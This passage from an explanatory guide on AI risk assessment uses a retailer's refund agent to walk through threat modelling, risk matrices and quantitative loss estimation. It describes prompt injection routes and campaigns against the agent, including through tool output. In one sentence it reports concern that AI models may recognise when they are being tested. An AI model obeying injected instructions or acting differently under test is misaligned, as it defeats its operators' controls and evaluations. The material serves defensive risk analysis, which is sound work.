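| STRIDE | Weak points across the whole diagram, including dull ones such as missing records | Attacks that don't fit the six classes, and honest mistakes |
| Attack trees | Combinations of steps, and places to interrupt them | Goals that nobody put at the top |
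| MITRE ATLAS | Known techniques against AI systems | New techniques, and flaws in the company's own procedures |
| OWASP lists | Common weaknesses of language models and agents | Less common weaknesses, and details of the business |
| STPA | Harm from timing, feedback and misunderstandings | Specialised attacks that the analysts don't already know |

STRIDE and STPA are the best pair for the refund agent, and the retailer can use the catalogues as a check afterwards. If it has time for only one pass, it should at least ask the STPA questions about refunds, because issuing a refund is the action that moves money.

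### What NIST's 2026 draft adds on agents

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. Vassilev and colleagues covered the field at length in their 2025 taxonomy but wrote only two paragraphs about agents. They noted that agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying models, and that tools increase the possible harm because a hijacked agent can run code or send out data. They described security research on agents as still in its early stages.

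NIST's November 2026 draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and gives them their own index, next to the general one. The retailer can use the index to refer to a particular attack precisely in its threat model. In the 2025 edition, for instance, indirect prompt injection had the identifier NISTAML.015. If the retailer and its supplier both cite an identifier, they are less likely to use "injection" for different things. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until December 18, 2026, and entries may change, so the retailer should record which edition it used.

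A single entry in the taxonomy can require several risk scenarios. Vassilev and colleagues' index lists direct prompt injection under four attacker goals: disrupting the service, corrupting the system's behaviour, compromising privacy and misusing the model. For the retailer, this technique could lead to a lost refund, a leaked payment record or a chat service that stops working. These consequences fall under different limits, so each needs its own scenario.

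The threat model in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) covers routes in more detail, listing 14 ways to inject instructions into a system of several agents. Three go through user input, four through the output of tools, four through messages between agents, and three through the program that coordinates the agents. The refund agent works alone, so the retailer can set aside the last two groups, but it should count a customer's own AI agent as user input.

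That leaves seven routes, and the four through tools are the easiest to overlook. In Nandy's trials on a six-agent system, injection through tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts. The retailer shouldn't use this figure as an estimate for its own system, but it is a good reason to keep delivery notes on the list.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and the 2026 draft also concentrates on attacks. A retailer could therefore work through every entry in the taxonomy without listing double refunds as a risk.

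### Five scenarios for the refund agent

The team turns a route into a risk scenario by writing down its cause, steps, consequence and existing controls. The retailer's agent may issue a refund only when company records show that the purchase qualifies, and it passes claims about damaged or missing goods to staff. The fraudster therefore can't get a refund from the agent just by lying, and has to make it disregard its instructions.

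| Scenario | Cause | Steps | Consequence | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered injections | Fraudsters acting separately | Each puts an instruction in a chat or delivery note, and the agent pays one forbidden refund | Many small losses, which count towards the $40,000 annual limit | Login, and the agent's instructions to follow the policy |
| Repeated injection | A person or group with many accounts | They try different wordings until one works, then reuse it until the retailer blocks it | One large loss, which could exceed the $200,000 campaign limit | The same, plus staff who can stop the agent |
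| Payment data leak | A fraudster, combined with a fault in the access rules | The agent looks up another customer's record and repeats the details in the chat | A breach of the ban, and harm to the other customer | The agent has no credentials for other customers' payment records |
| Wrong decision | The agent misreads the policy or an honest request | It pays a refund that isn't due, or refuses one that is | A loss for the retailer or the customer | Staff take over difficult conversations |
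| Double refund | The payment system confirms a refund late | The agent's software sends the request again | The retailer pays twice | None |

The retailer carries forward scattered injections and repeated injection as two separate scenarios because their losses build up differently, even though both use prompt injection. Scattered attempts succeed or fail more or less independently, so the yearly loss depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. In a repeated injection campaign, the first success makes the next one much more likely, and the loss depends mainly on how long the retailer takes to notice.

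The team also has to decide which scenario covers an injection that spreads. Suppose a fraudster posts a working injection online and hundreds of strangers each use it once. If the team defined a campaign by who commits the fraud, it would count these as scattered attempts. The retailer should count them as one campaign, because they exploit the same weakness and one fix would stop them all. The scattered scenario then contains only injections that win a single refund, so the team doesn't count any loss twice.

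The other three scenarios stay in the risk register, which lists each risk with its evidence, owner and controls. The retailer has already decided that no leak of payment data is acceptable, so its main job there is to check the access rules. The fraud limits don't cover wrong decisions or double refunds. The obvious fix for double refunds is to make the payment system reject a second refund for the same purchase.

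### ThreatFinderAI and the step from threats to losses

The five scenarios contain no estimates yet. An early attempt to join the two kinds of work in one tool was ThreatFinderAI, which von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) presented in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. It starts from the things worth protecting and takes the user through seven steps:

1. Choose the business purpose, the key asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
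2. Draw the system with a set of 72 labelled symbols for AI components.
3. Let the software extract the list of assets from the drawing.
4. Search for threats to those assets in ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a catalogue from the EU's cybersecurity agency.
5. Select the threats that apply.
6. Choose controls from those that the catalogues suggest.
7. Estimate the losses that could remain, and simulate them.

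In the last step, experts give low and high estimates of the number of events and the cost of each, and say how confident they are in each range. The software then draws 100,000 random combinations to produce a spread of possible losses.

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the first six steps on a platform for sharing clinical data. Four experts in security and data science had already drawn up a threat model by hand and found 44 threats. The tool's catalogue held 96, including all 44. Seven people without security expertise then used the tool on the same platform, and the experts assessed their work. The four who found every relevant threat were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI.

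This is encouraging, but the test was easier than real threat modelling. The catalogue already contained every threat in the experts' model, so participants had to recognise the right entries rather than think of new ones. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool. The seven usability scores averaged about 62 on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The researchers considered this acceptable, though usability specialists commonly treat 68 as average.

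The test case for the loss estimates was a law firm considering a language model to draft objection letters from customer records and case files. The tool suggested six threats to the confidentiality of the data. The team removed those that arise only while training a model, which left three. The firm was already familiar with one, theft from the existing customer database, so the team concentrated on the other two, in which sensitive data leaks through the prompt or the output. It then described three costly outcomes that could follow.

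| Outcome | Estimated events in ten years | Estimated loss per event (Swiss francs) | Simulated median loss | Loss exceeded in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

The results seem inconsistent with the experts' estimates. Von der Assen and colleagues describe the results as annualised, although the estimates cover ten years. Even as ten-year totals, they look too high. In every row, a fifth of the runs exceeded the highest estimated number of events multiplied by the highest estimated loss, which is 300,000 francs for legal disputes. The experts were 95% confident in both ranges, so some runs should exceed that product, but far fewer than a fifth.

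The "expected" loss in the tool is also a median, the amount that half the runs exceed. The retailer's $40,000 limit applies to an average, which a few very large losses can push well above the median. If the retailer compared the median with its limit, it could appear to meet the limit even though its average loss was above it.

Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because there is so little data on AI losses. They defend the simulation mainly as a way to start a discussion about risk. It did that for the law firm, where lost customers stood out as the largest danger. The case study is weak evidence that a system is within a numerical limit. Its lasting contribution is the order of work, which lets readers trace every loss estimate to a particular asset on a diagram.

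Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 and found only eight suitable studies of threat modelling for AI, four of them on generative AI. They applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to the email system and compared the results with OWASP's list for language models. The methods identified different threats, and all were of limited help with some risks, particularly those involving the software supply chain and human behaviour. The retailer depends on a supplier's model and its own staff's judgement, so it should examine both without relying on a tool.

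The 2026 medical studies estimate risk from attack trees instead of estimating loss directly from a threat. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) groups attacks by the attacker's goal. A tree makes the estimate easier to challenge, because a reader can dispute one step without rejecting the whole figure.

### Signs of a weak threat model

Three faults are common, and a reviewer can spot each in the finished document without knowing much about the system.

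A threat list copied from a catalogue usually keeps the catalogue's order and wording. It may cover poisoned training data at length, even though the retailer doesn't train a model, and barely mention refunds. Another sign of copying is that the list includes no rejected threats, since no system is exposed to everything in a catalogue. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* sets a better example by listing the STRIDE threats it excludes and the reason for each. The retailer could record that it excluded attacks through messages between agents because it has only one agent. If it adds a second, the team will know to revisit that exclusion.

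Other teams diagram only the model, its inputs and its outputs, so every scenario ends with offensive or false text. With an agent, the worst consequences usually come after the model has produced its text. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) examines a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and applies STRIDE to five components: the model, the software that hosts it, the server that provides the tools, the external data stores and the server that grants permissions. A reviewer of the retailer's document can check that at least one scenario reaches the payment system.

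Leaving out honest mistakes is the easiest fault to miss in a threat model, because a document full of attackers looks thorough. Its "cause" column lists only people with bad intentions, and its controls are all filters, passwords and access rules. The threat modelling method can encourage this omission. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* treats data flows within a single trust boundary as secure because the parts trust each other. This is a reasonable way to limit a search for attackers, but the retailer's agent and payment system could sit inside the same boundary, so the retailer could miss the double refund that happens between them. The retailer can correct for this by writing, for each action the agent can perform, at least one scenario in which everyone involved means well.

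## Rating risks with words and ordered scales

The retailer's threat model has five scenarios, and its team doesn't have time to study all of them in depth. Rating them in words is a quick way to decide where to start. But the ratings are only useful if people who see the same evidence choose roughly the same words.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1, 2012) supplies a full set of rating scales. NIST wrote it for information security in general, and the AI RMF doesn't require its use. The guide replaced a 2002 edition, and NIST's page for it listed no later version in March 2026.

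### Agreeing on what the words mean

Even trained specialists disagree about what ordinary probability words mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional forecasters at Scotland's avalanche service how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten gave 50 or fewer. This may be because even a 10% chance of an avalanche is alarming, so "unlikely" can seem the wrong word for it. Similarly, the retailer's team might call a 10% chance of a payment data leak "likely" and a 10% chance of a late reply "unlikely".

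Written definitions help if readers see them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Adding a link to the official definitions raised the overlap only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people given the link opened it. Printing the numbers in brackets after each phrase raised it to 66%. The retailer should therefore write "low (less than once a year)" in its risk register rather than leave the definition in an appendix.

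NIST uses five levels for both likelihood and impact. The frequencies in the table apply to errors, accidents and natural events.

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | More than 100 times a year | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 10 to 100 times a year | A severe or catastrophic effect |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 times a year | A serious effect |
| Low | Less than once a year, but more than once in ten years | A limited effect |
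| Very low | Less than once in ten years | A negligible effect |

NIST rates the likelihood of attacks with phrases such as "highly likely" and with scores that it warns are not true probabilities, but it gives no frequencies for them. The retailer also needs to define NIST's impact levels more precisely before using them. Moderate impact includes "significant financial loss" and high impact includes "major financial loss", so two people could easily rate the same loss differently. The retailer can define high impact as any loss above its $200,000 limit for one campaign.

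### Making the rating

Each member of the team judges likelihood and impact separately, because a frightening outcome can seem more probable than it is. For an attack, NIST divides likelihood into two judgements. The first is how likely someone is to try within a stated period, given the attackers' intentions, abilities and choice of targets. The second is how likely an attempt is to cause harm. A table in the guide combines the two into an overall likelihood.

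Team members should write down their ratings before they discuss them. If the most senior person speaks first, others may shift their ratings towards that person's, and the team will lose the original spread, which is its best evidence of how uncertain the rating is. When the ratings differ widely, the discussion often reveals that people had different events in mind. One person may have pictured a single forbidden refund and another a month of them.

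The team then records the agreed rating and the reasons for it. NIST notes that recording the reasons makes it easier for other experts to reproduce a rating, and for the organisation to repeat the assessment later and compare results. If someone still disagrees, the record should also include that person's rating and reasons.

Finally, the team looks up the level of risk in NIST's combination table. High and very high likelihood give the same risk levels, so they share a column.

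| Impact | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High or very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |

### Two scenarios with the same rating

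The first case is scattered injections, in which separate fraudsters each trick the agent into one forbidden refund. With 2.4 million conversations a year, someone will almost certainly try, and at least one attempt will almost certainly work, so the overall likelihood is very high. The impact of one refund is low, so the table gives a **low** risk.

In the repeated injection scenario, one group reuses wording that works. The team judges that a group is somewhat likely to try this during the year (moderate) but unlikely to take a very large sum before staff stop the attack (low). NIST's rule combines these into a low likelihood. The impact is high because the loss could exceed $200,000. For a low likelihood and a high impact, the table again gives a **low** risk.

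If one member of the team thinks the group's chance of success is moderate, the campaign's overall likelihood and risk both become moderate. A reader who saw only the word "low" would not know that a single disputed judgement could raise the rating, which is a good reason to record dissent.

The rating for scattered injections depends more on what the team counts as an event. In NIST's table, a risk's level is never higher than its impact level, however often the event happens. If the team rates the impact of a single refund, ten thousand refunds a year would still be a low risk. If it rates the whole year's loss instead, the impact might be moderate, and so would the risk. NIST warns that when the same risk occurs repeatedly, the total harm can exceed what the organisation first assessed, but the table doesn't adjust for this.

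### How a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

Tables that combine likelihood and impact in this way are called risk matrices. Cox (2008) examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

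A matrix with four cells shows how this happens. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A risk rates high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Probability | Impact | Probability × impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |

Risk B gets the higher rating even though its expected harm is about 30% smaller, because the matrix records only which side of 0.5 each value is on. Risk A's probability is just below 0.5, and its near-maximum impact can't make up for that.

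The problem is worst when probability falls as impact rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, in which the two values always add up to the same number. If that number is 0.75, a risk with probability 0.35 and impact 0.40 has a product of 0.14 but rates low, while one with probability 0.10 and impact 0.65 has a product of only 0.065 but rates medium. All the low risks have products above 0.125 and all the medium ones have products below it, so the matrix gets every comparison between a low and a medium risk wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

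The refund agent's two injection scenarios follow a similar pattern, in which one is frequent and cheap and the other is rare and expensive. Many organisations will find this pattern in their own lists of risks, because they have usually already acted on any risk that is both frequent and disastrous.

A finer grid reduces the errors but can't remove them. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with equal products lie along a curve that slopes downwards, while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. The curve cuts through cells, so some risks on either side of it get the wrong rating. Cox proposed a minimum standard, that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Under this standard, a top cell can't share an edge with a bottom cell, so a matrix needs at least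 three levels. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported on a review of industry papers in which most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, including some red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

NIST's table meets Cox's minimum standard, at least if one treats the guide's scores from 0 to 100 as percentages. The smallest very high risk then has a product of

0.80 × 0.96 ≈ 0.77,

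and the largest very low risk has a product of

1.00 × 0.04 = 0.04.

The levels between them overlap, however. An event that is certain to happen and has an impact of 0.20 rates low, though its likelihood times its impact is 0.20, while an event with 0.21 for both rates moderate with a product of about 0.04. The table reliably separates the worst risks from the most trivial, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a low risk deserves less attention than a moderate one.

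### How much the reversals matter in practice

Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, agrees with Cox's conclusions but objects that people rarely, if ever, use two-by-two matrices. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in a larger matrix with real data. They took estimates of how common 12 infections were, mostly among Canadian blood donors, and judged the severity of each. The more severe infections were generally much rarer, the condition Cox warned about. Even so, every infection rated medium had a larger product of prevalence and severity than every infection rated low. They found a reversal only after adding invented data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones.

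However, the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but shouldn't base decisions on a matrix alone.

Their data also give a reason to doubt that the product is the correct answer. HIV was in the highest severity category but so rare among donors that its product was 0.1, while the TT virus was in the lowest category but so common that its product was 3. Ranking by product would make the TT virus 30 times as great a risk as HIV, which few doctors would accept. Cox's reversals are errors only for someone who cares about average harm. The retailer, which also limits the loss from a single campaign, could reasonably rank a rare, ruinous loss above a frequent small one with a larger product. But it should choose that ranking openly, and a matrix can produce it by accident.

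### Replacing the words with scores

Many teams number the levels and multiply the numbers, which seems more precise. NIST calls a method semi-quantitative if it uses numbers whose meaning doesn't carry over to other contexts. Suppose the retailer numbers its levels from 1 to 5. Scattered injections score 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the campaign scores 2 and 4:

5 × 2 = 10 and 2 × 4 = 8.

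Scattered injections now look 25% worse. But the retailer could just as well have used 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, with each level five times the one before. The scores would then be

625 × 5 = 3,125 and 5 × 125 = 625,

and scattered injections would look five times as bad, although nobody had learned anything new about either scenario. NIST's own scores have a further trap for anyone who multiplies them. On its scale from 0 to 10, a very low likelihood scores 0, so an unlikely catastrophe would have a risk of zero.

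Numbers with growing steps are still better labels when the levels themselves grow that way, as in the UK's National Risk Register, where each likelihood band is five times the last. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, in which labels with growing steps helped participants understand such a matrix. A matrix did not always work better than a short paragraph of text, so a team presenting two or three risks to an executive may do just as well with a few sentences.

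### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Scores mean more if each level stands for a definite range. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use such ranges for general-purpose AI. They adapt a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries that traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how probable and severe each one is. In many engineered systems, analysts can combine the known failure rates of the parts, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into such parts, and new models may fail in ways that old ones didn't. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities.

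Assessors enter their work in a workbook, which organises the search for hazards under four headings:

- capabilities, or what the system can do;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or hacking;
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act;
- impact domains, or the people, institutions and parts of the natural world that it could harm.

The assessor traces a route from one of the first three to the fourth. For instance, a model's skill at persuasive writing might let criminals send thousands of convincing messages in a bank's name. Some customers would lose their savings, and others would stop trusting genuine warnings from the bank. The assessor places the harm at one of six Harm Severity Levels, chooses a likelihood band, and records the evidence and assumptions. Reference examples help assessors use the levels consistently. The workbook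 combines the estimates for all routes into a report card.

Two of the framework's exercises would also help a smaller project. In one, the assessor imagines a single feature of the system at its highest plausible level and holds everything else constant. The retailer might ask what would happen if the agent could issue refunds of any size while its conversational skill stayed the same. In the other, the assessor considers harm from failure separately from harm from success. An agent that misreads the refund policy has failed at its task, but one instructed to keep refunds down might succeed too well, by talking customers out of money the retailer owes them. A test that measures only errors would probably miss this second kind of harm.

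Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many risks roughly rather than a few precisely, and defend giving "a mediocre answer to the right question". In their view, frameworks such as the AI RMF focus on organisational processes and tend to defer to AI providers' priorities, without quantifying risk or addressing broader harm to society. They also criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for putting complex risks into oversimplified categories. Their own bands are also coarse, but the numerical ranges give critics a definite claim to dispute.

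The bands limit what a report card can prove. If a likelihood band and a severity band each span a factor of ten, two risks in the same pair of bands can differ by a factor of

10 × 10 = 100.

This is precise enough to distinguish a possible catastrophe from a nuisance, but it would rarely show whether the retailer's expected loss was below $40,000. Wisakanto and colleagues also rely heavily on the method's record in other industries, where analysts had more failure data and systems changed less. A good test of the workbook would be to have several teams assess the same AI system and see whether their report cards agreed.

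### When a rating is enough

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions. This would solve many of the problems above, but NIST points out that the expert time it takes can outweigh the benefit. A numerical estimate is also less rigorous if it contains subjective judgements that the reader can't see. NIST considers a rating based on a few factors appropriate early in a project, when the team knows little about the system or its attackers.

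Ratings can also include harms that are hard to price. NIST's examples of harm to individuals include psychological mistreatment and damage to reputation. If the refund agent wrongly accuses a customer of fraud, the retailer could easily work out the cost of an apology and a voucher, but that figure would be a poor measure of the harm to the customer. A written scale lets the team call the harm serious and explain why. This is still a value judgement, so the team should ask customers, or people who speak for them, whether the scale reflects what matters to customers.

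A rating can show what the team doesn't know, but only if the team records its confidence separately. "Moderate" might mean that good evidence supports a middle rating, or that nobody knew and the middle seemed safe. The register should therefore have a column for confidence and allow "unknown" as an answer.

A rating is enough when every plausible value within its level would lead to the same decision. For example, the retailer doesn't need to estimate losses from double refunds or payment data leaks, because it would make the cheap fix for double refunds and forbid payment data leaks whatever the estimates were.

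Ratings are a poor basis for choosing between controls because they can hide large reductions in likelihood. Under NIST's table, a risk with low impact rates low at every likelihood from low to very high. The retailer could buy a filter that cut successful injections from more than 100 a year to less than one, and the rating would stay the same.

The retailer also cannot add ratings together. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. But the $40,000 limit applies to the total from all types of fraud, and several low risks could easily exceed it together. If the retailer accepted every low-rated risk without further study, it would accept both injection scenarios before comparing either with its limits. It therefore needs to estimate both in dollars.

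## Estimating likelihood and loss in numbers

Both of the retailer's injection scenarios were rated "low". To compare them with the retailer's limits of $40,000 a year in expected loss and $200,000 for any one campaign, the team has to estimate how often fraudsters will try, how often they will succeed and how much each success will cost.

### Breaking a scenario into quantities

Few people could say offhand how much the retailer will lose to prompt injection next year. They will probably do better with five smaller questions, whose answers the team then multiplies:

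expected annual loss = exposure × attempt rate × success rate × repetitions × loss per success.

Exposure is the number of chances for something to go wrong, which for the agent is the number of conversations. Repetitions are the number of times a fraudster can use a working trick before someone stops it.

| Quantity | Scattered injections | Repeated injection |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2.4 million conversations a year | One year of operation |
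| Attempt rate | 1 in 2,000 conversations | 10% chance a year of a successful campaign |
| Success rate | 5% | Already included in the 10% |
| Repetitions | One refund | 50 refunds an hour for 48 hours |
| Loss per success | $400 | $400 |

For scattered injections, the team expects 1,200 attempts a year, of which 60 succeed:

1,200 × 5% × $400 = $24,000 a year.

A campaign would win 50 × 48 = 2,400 refunds and cost the retailer 2,400 × $400 = $960,000. With a 10% chance each year, the expected loss is

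10% × $960,000 = $96,000 a year.

Two risks with the same rating therefore differ fourfold, because repetitions turn a $400 loss into one of nearly a million dollars.

The 10% combines the chance that a group tries with the chance that it succeeds before staff stop it. The team could estimate these separately, for instance at 40% and 25% (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10). This helps if the fraud team knows more about the first and the engineers know more about the second.

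Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that splitting a step into smaller ones can also make an estimate worse. An expert judging a whole step draws on experience of how such steps usually turn out, while a list of smaller steps leaves out any route that nobody wrote down. Experts may also picture different routes for different steps, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when an expert can estimate each step. They also keep a step whole if data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

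### Event trees and the average year

An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever things could turn out differently. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. To find the expected loss, the team multiplies each path's probability by its loss and adds the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

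The refund agent's tree needs only one fork if the team assumes at most one campaign a year.

| Path | Probability | Loss that year | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 90% | $24,000 | $21,600 |
| One campaign | 10% | $984,000 | $98,400 |
| Expected loss | | | $120,000 |

The expected loss of $120,000 a year is three times the retailer's limit, but it is an average that no actual year would match. The retailer would lose about $24,000 in nine years out of ten and nearly $1 million in the tenth, when a campaign occurs. If it set aside $120,000 every year, it would have far more than it needed in most years and far too little in a campaign year.

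The average is still the right figure to compare with the $40,000 limit, because the median annual loss of $24,000 would be the same even if a campaign were ten times as expensive. The team needs to compare the $200,000 limit with the loss from the campaign itself, which is $960,000, almost five times what the retailer said it could accept.

### FAIR and Bayesian networks

Computer security already has a standard way to organise such estimates, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It has two main formulas:

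loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability,

risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude.

"Vulnerability" here means the probability that an attempt succeeds. For scattered injections, the threat event frequency is 1,200 a year and the vulnerability is 5%, so the loss event frequency is 60 a year. FAIR uses the same arithmetic as the retailer's estimate, but it provides common definitions, and analysts using it give a range of values for each factor.

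Jackson and colleagues point out that some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent. For refund fraud they probably aren't, because more people will try a trick once they hear that it works. Suppose half of all years bring 600 attempts with a 2.5% success rate, and the other half bring 1,800 attempts with a 7.5% success rate. The averages are still 1,200 attempts and 5%, but the retailer pays 15 forbidden refunds in a quiet year and 135 in a busy one, an average of 75 instead of 60. The expected loss therefore rises from $24,000 to $30,000.

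A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event or quantity, and arrows show which nodes directly affect which others. The team gives each node a probability for every combination of the nodes that point to it, called its parents. The probability of a complete set of outcomes is the product over all the nodes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

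The network also shows how to revise an estimate after an event. Suppose the supplier's model is equally likely to be easy or hard to trick, and the yearly chance of a campaign is 18% if it is easy and 2% if it is hard. The average is the retailer's 10%. If a campaign then happens, the probability that the model is easy to trick rises from 50% to

(0.50 × 0.18) ÷ 0.10 = 90%.

If the retailer keeps the same model and adds no controls, the chance of another campaign the next year is

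0.90 × 18% + 0.10 × 2% = 16.4%.

A team that treated the years as independent would still be using 10%.

The work of building these networks grows quickly with the number of quantities. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Its estimates are only as reliable as the data behind each node. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for judging whether a model's cyber risk is intolerable, but warns that no single benchmark can settle the question. For two fraud scenarios, the retailer needs only an event tree and a written note on which quantities are likely to rise together.

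### Where the numbers come from

The retailer can count its conversations, look up its average refund, and use its records of fraud against human staff to estimate how often people will try to cheat the agent. The team can test the agent to replace its guess of a 5% success rate with a measured one, but the 10% chance of a campaign will remain a judgement.

Incident data usually need more interpretation than this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion to the methodology paper, wanted to know how many groups of about ten criminals carry out one type of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. No published figure existed. They started with roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs, and narrowed the number down:

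1. About 200 of the 700 are groups of the right size.
2. About 40% of those, or 80, attack companies of the right size.
3. About 40% of the 80, or 32, both steal data and encrypt it.
4. About 29% of the 32, or roughly 10, break in through a software vulnerability.

Several of these shares are little more than assumptions, so the result is a range. The most likely number is 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40.

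Three methods gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attempts per group a year. The researchers chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They found a report of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for each criminal. The report may have counted every scan or phishing email as an attempt. The retailer could make the same mistake by counting each message in a chat as a separate injection.

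Test results are plentiful but often measure the wrong thing. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will misuse it. Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper also worried that developers game benchmarks and that models may recognise when they are being tested.

Where data are lacking, the team has to ask experts. A calibrated expert's probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 10% chance occur about one time in ten. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each quantity, experts privately give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. Letting them choose this confidence level, instead of demanding a 90% range from everyone, helps reduce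 overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons and make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results.

The retailer can do a small version of this in an afternoon with people from its fraud, payments and engineering teams. Its risk register should record a low, best and high estimate for each quantity, with the confidence level, source and date. The entry for the success rate might read "5%, plausibly 2% to 10%, low confidence, team judgement, awaiting tests". The register should also record whether the best estimate is an average or the most likely value, because the two can differ a lot when the range is lopsided.

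The ransomware groups are a good example. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues fit a curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the average number of groups would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5, about a third more than the most likely number, 10. Multiplying several most likely values of this kind can give a result well below the true average.

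### Combining ranges by simulation

Monte Carlo simulation carries the ranges through to the final estimate, as the last step of ThreatFinderAI did:

1. Give each quantity a range and a curve showing which values are more likely.
2. Draw one value at random for each quantity.
3. Calculate the loss from those values.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Read off the average loss, the median, and the share of results above the limit.

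Readers need to know which kind of uncertainty the results include. If the success rate is exactly 5%, the number of successful injections would still vary by chance between about 45 and 75 in most years, for a loss of $18,000 to $30,000. If the team thinks the success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the expected loss could be from $9,600 to $48,000. Testing can narrow the second range but not the first.

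Murray and colleagues simulate only the second kind. Their results show how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, so a real year could easily fall outside their range. A simulation like theirs suits the retailer's $40,000 limit, which applies to an average. For the $200,000 limit, the team should simulate individual campaigns and count how many exceed it.

### From benchmark scores to annual damage

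The methodology paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its authors designed the method for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The method has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** In cybersecurity, combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities. The researchers kept a few that were common or plausible and in which AI was likely to help.
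2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** This baseline draws on past incidents and expert review.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** So far these are benchmarks, because they are cheap and work for many models.
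5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
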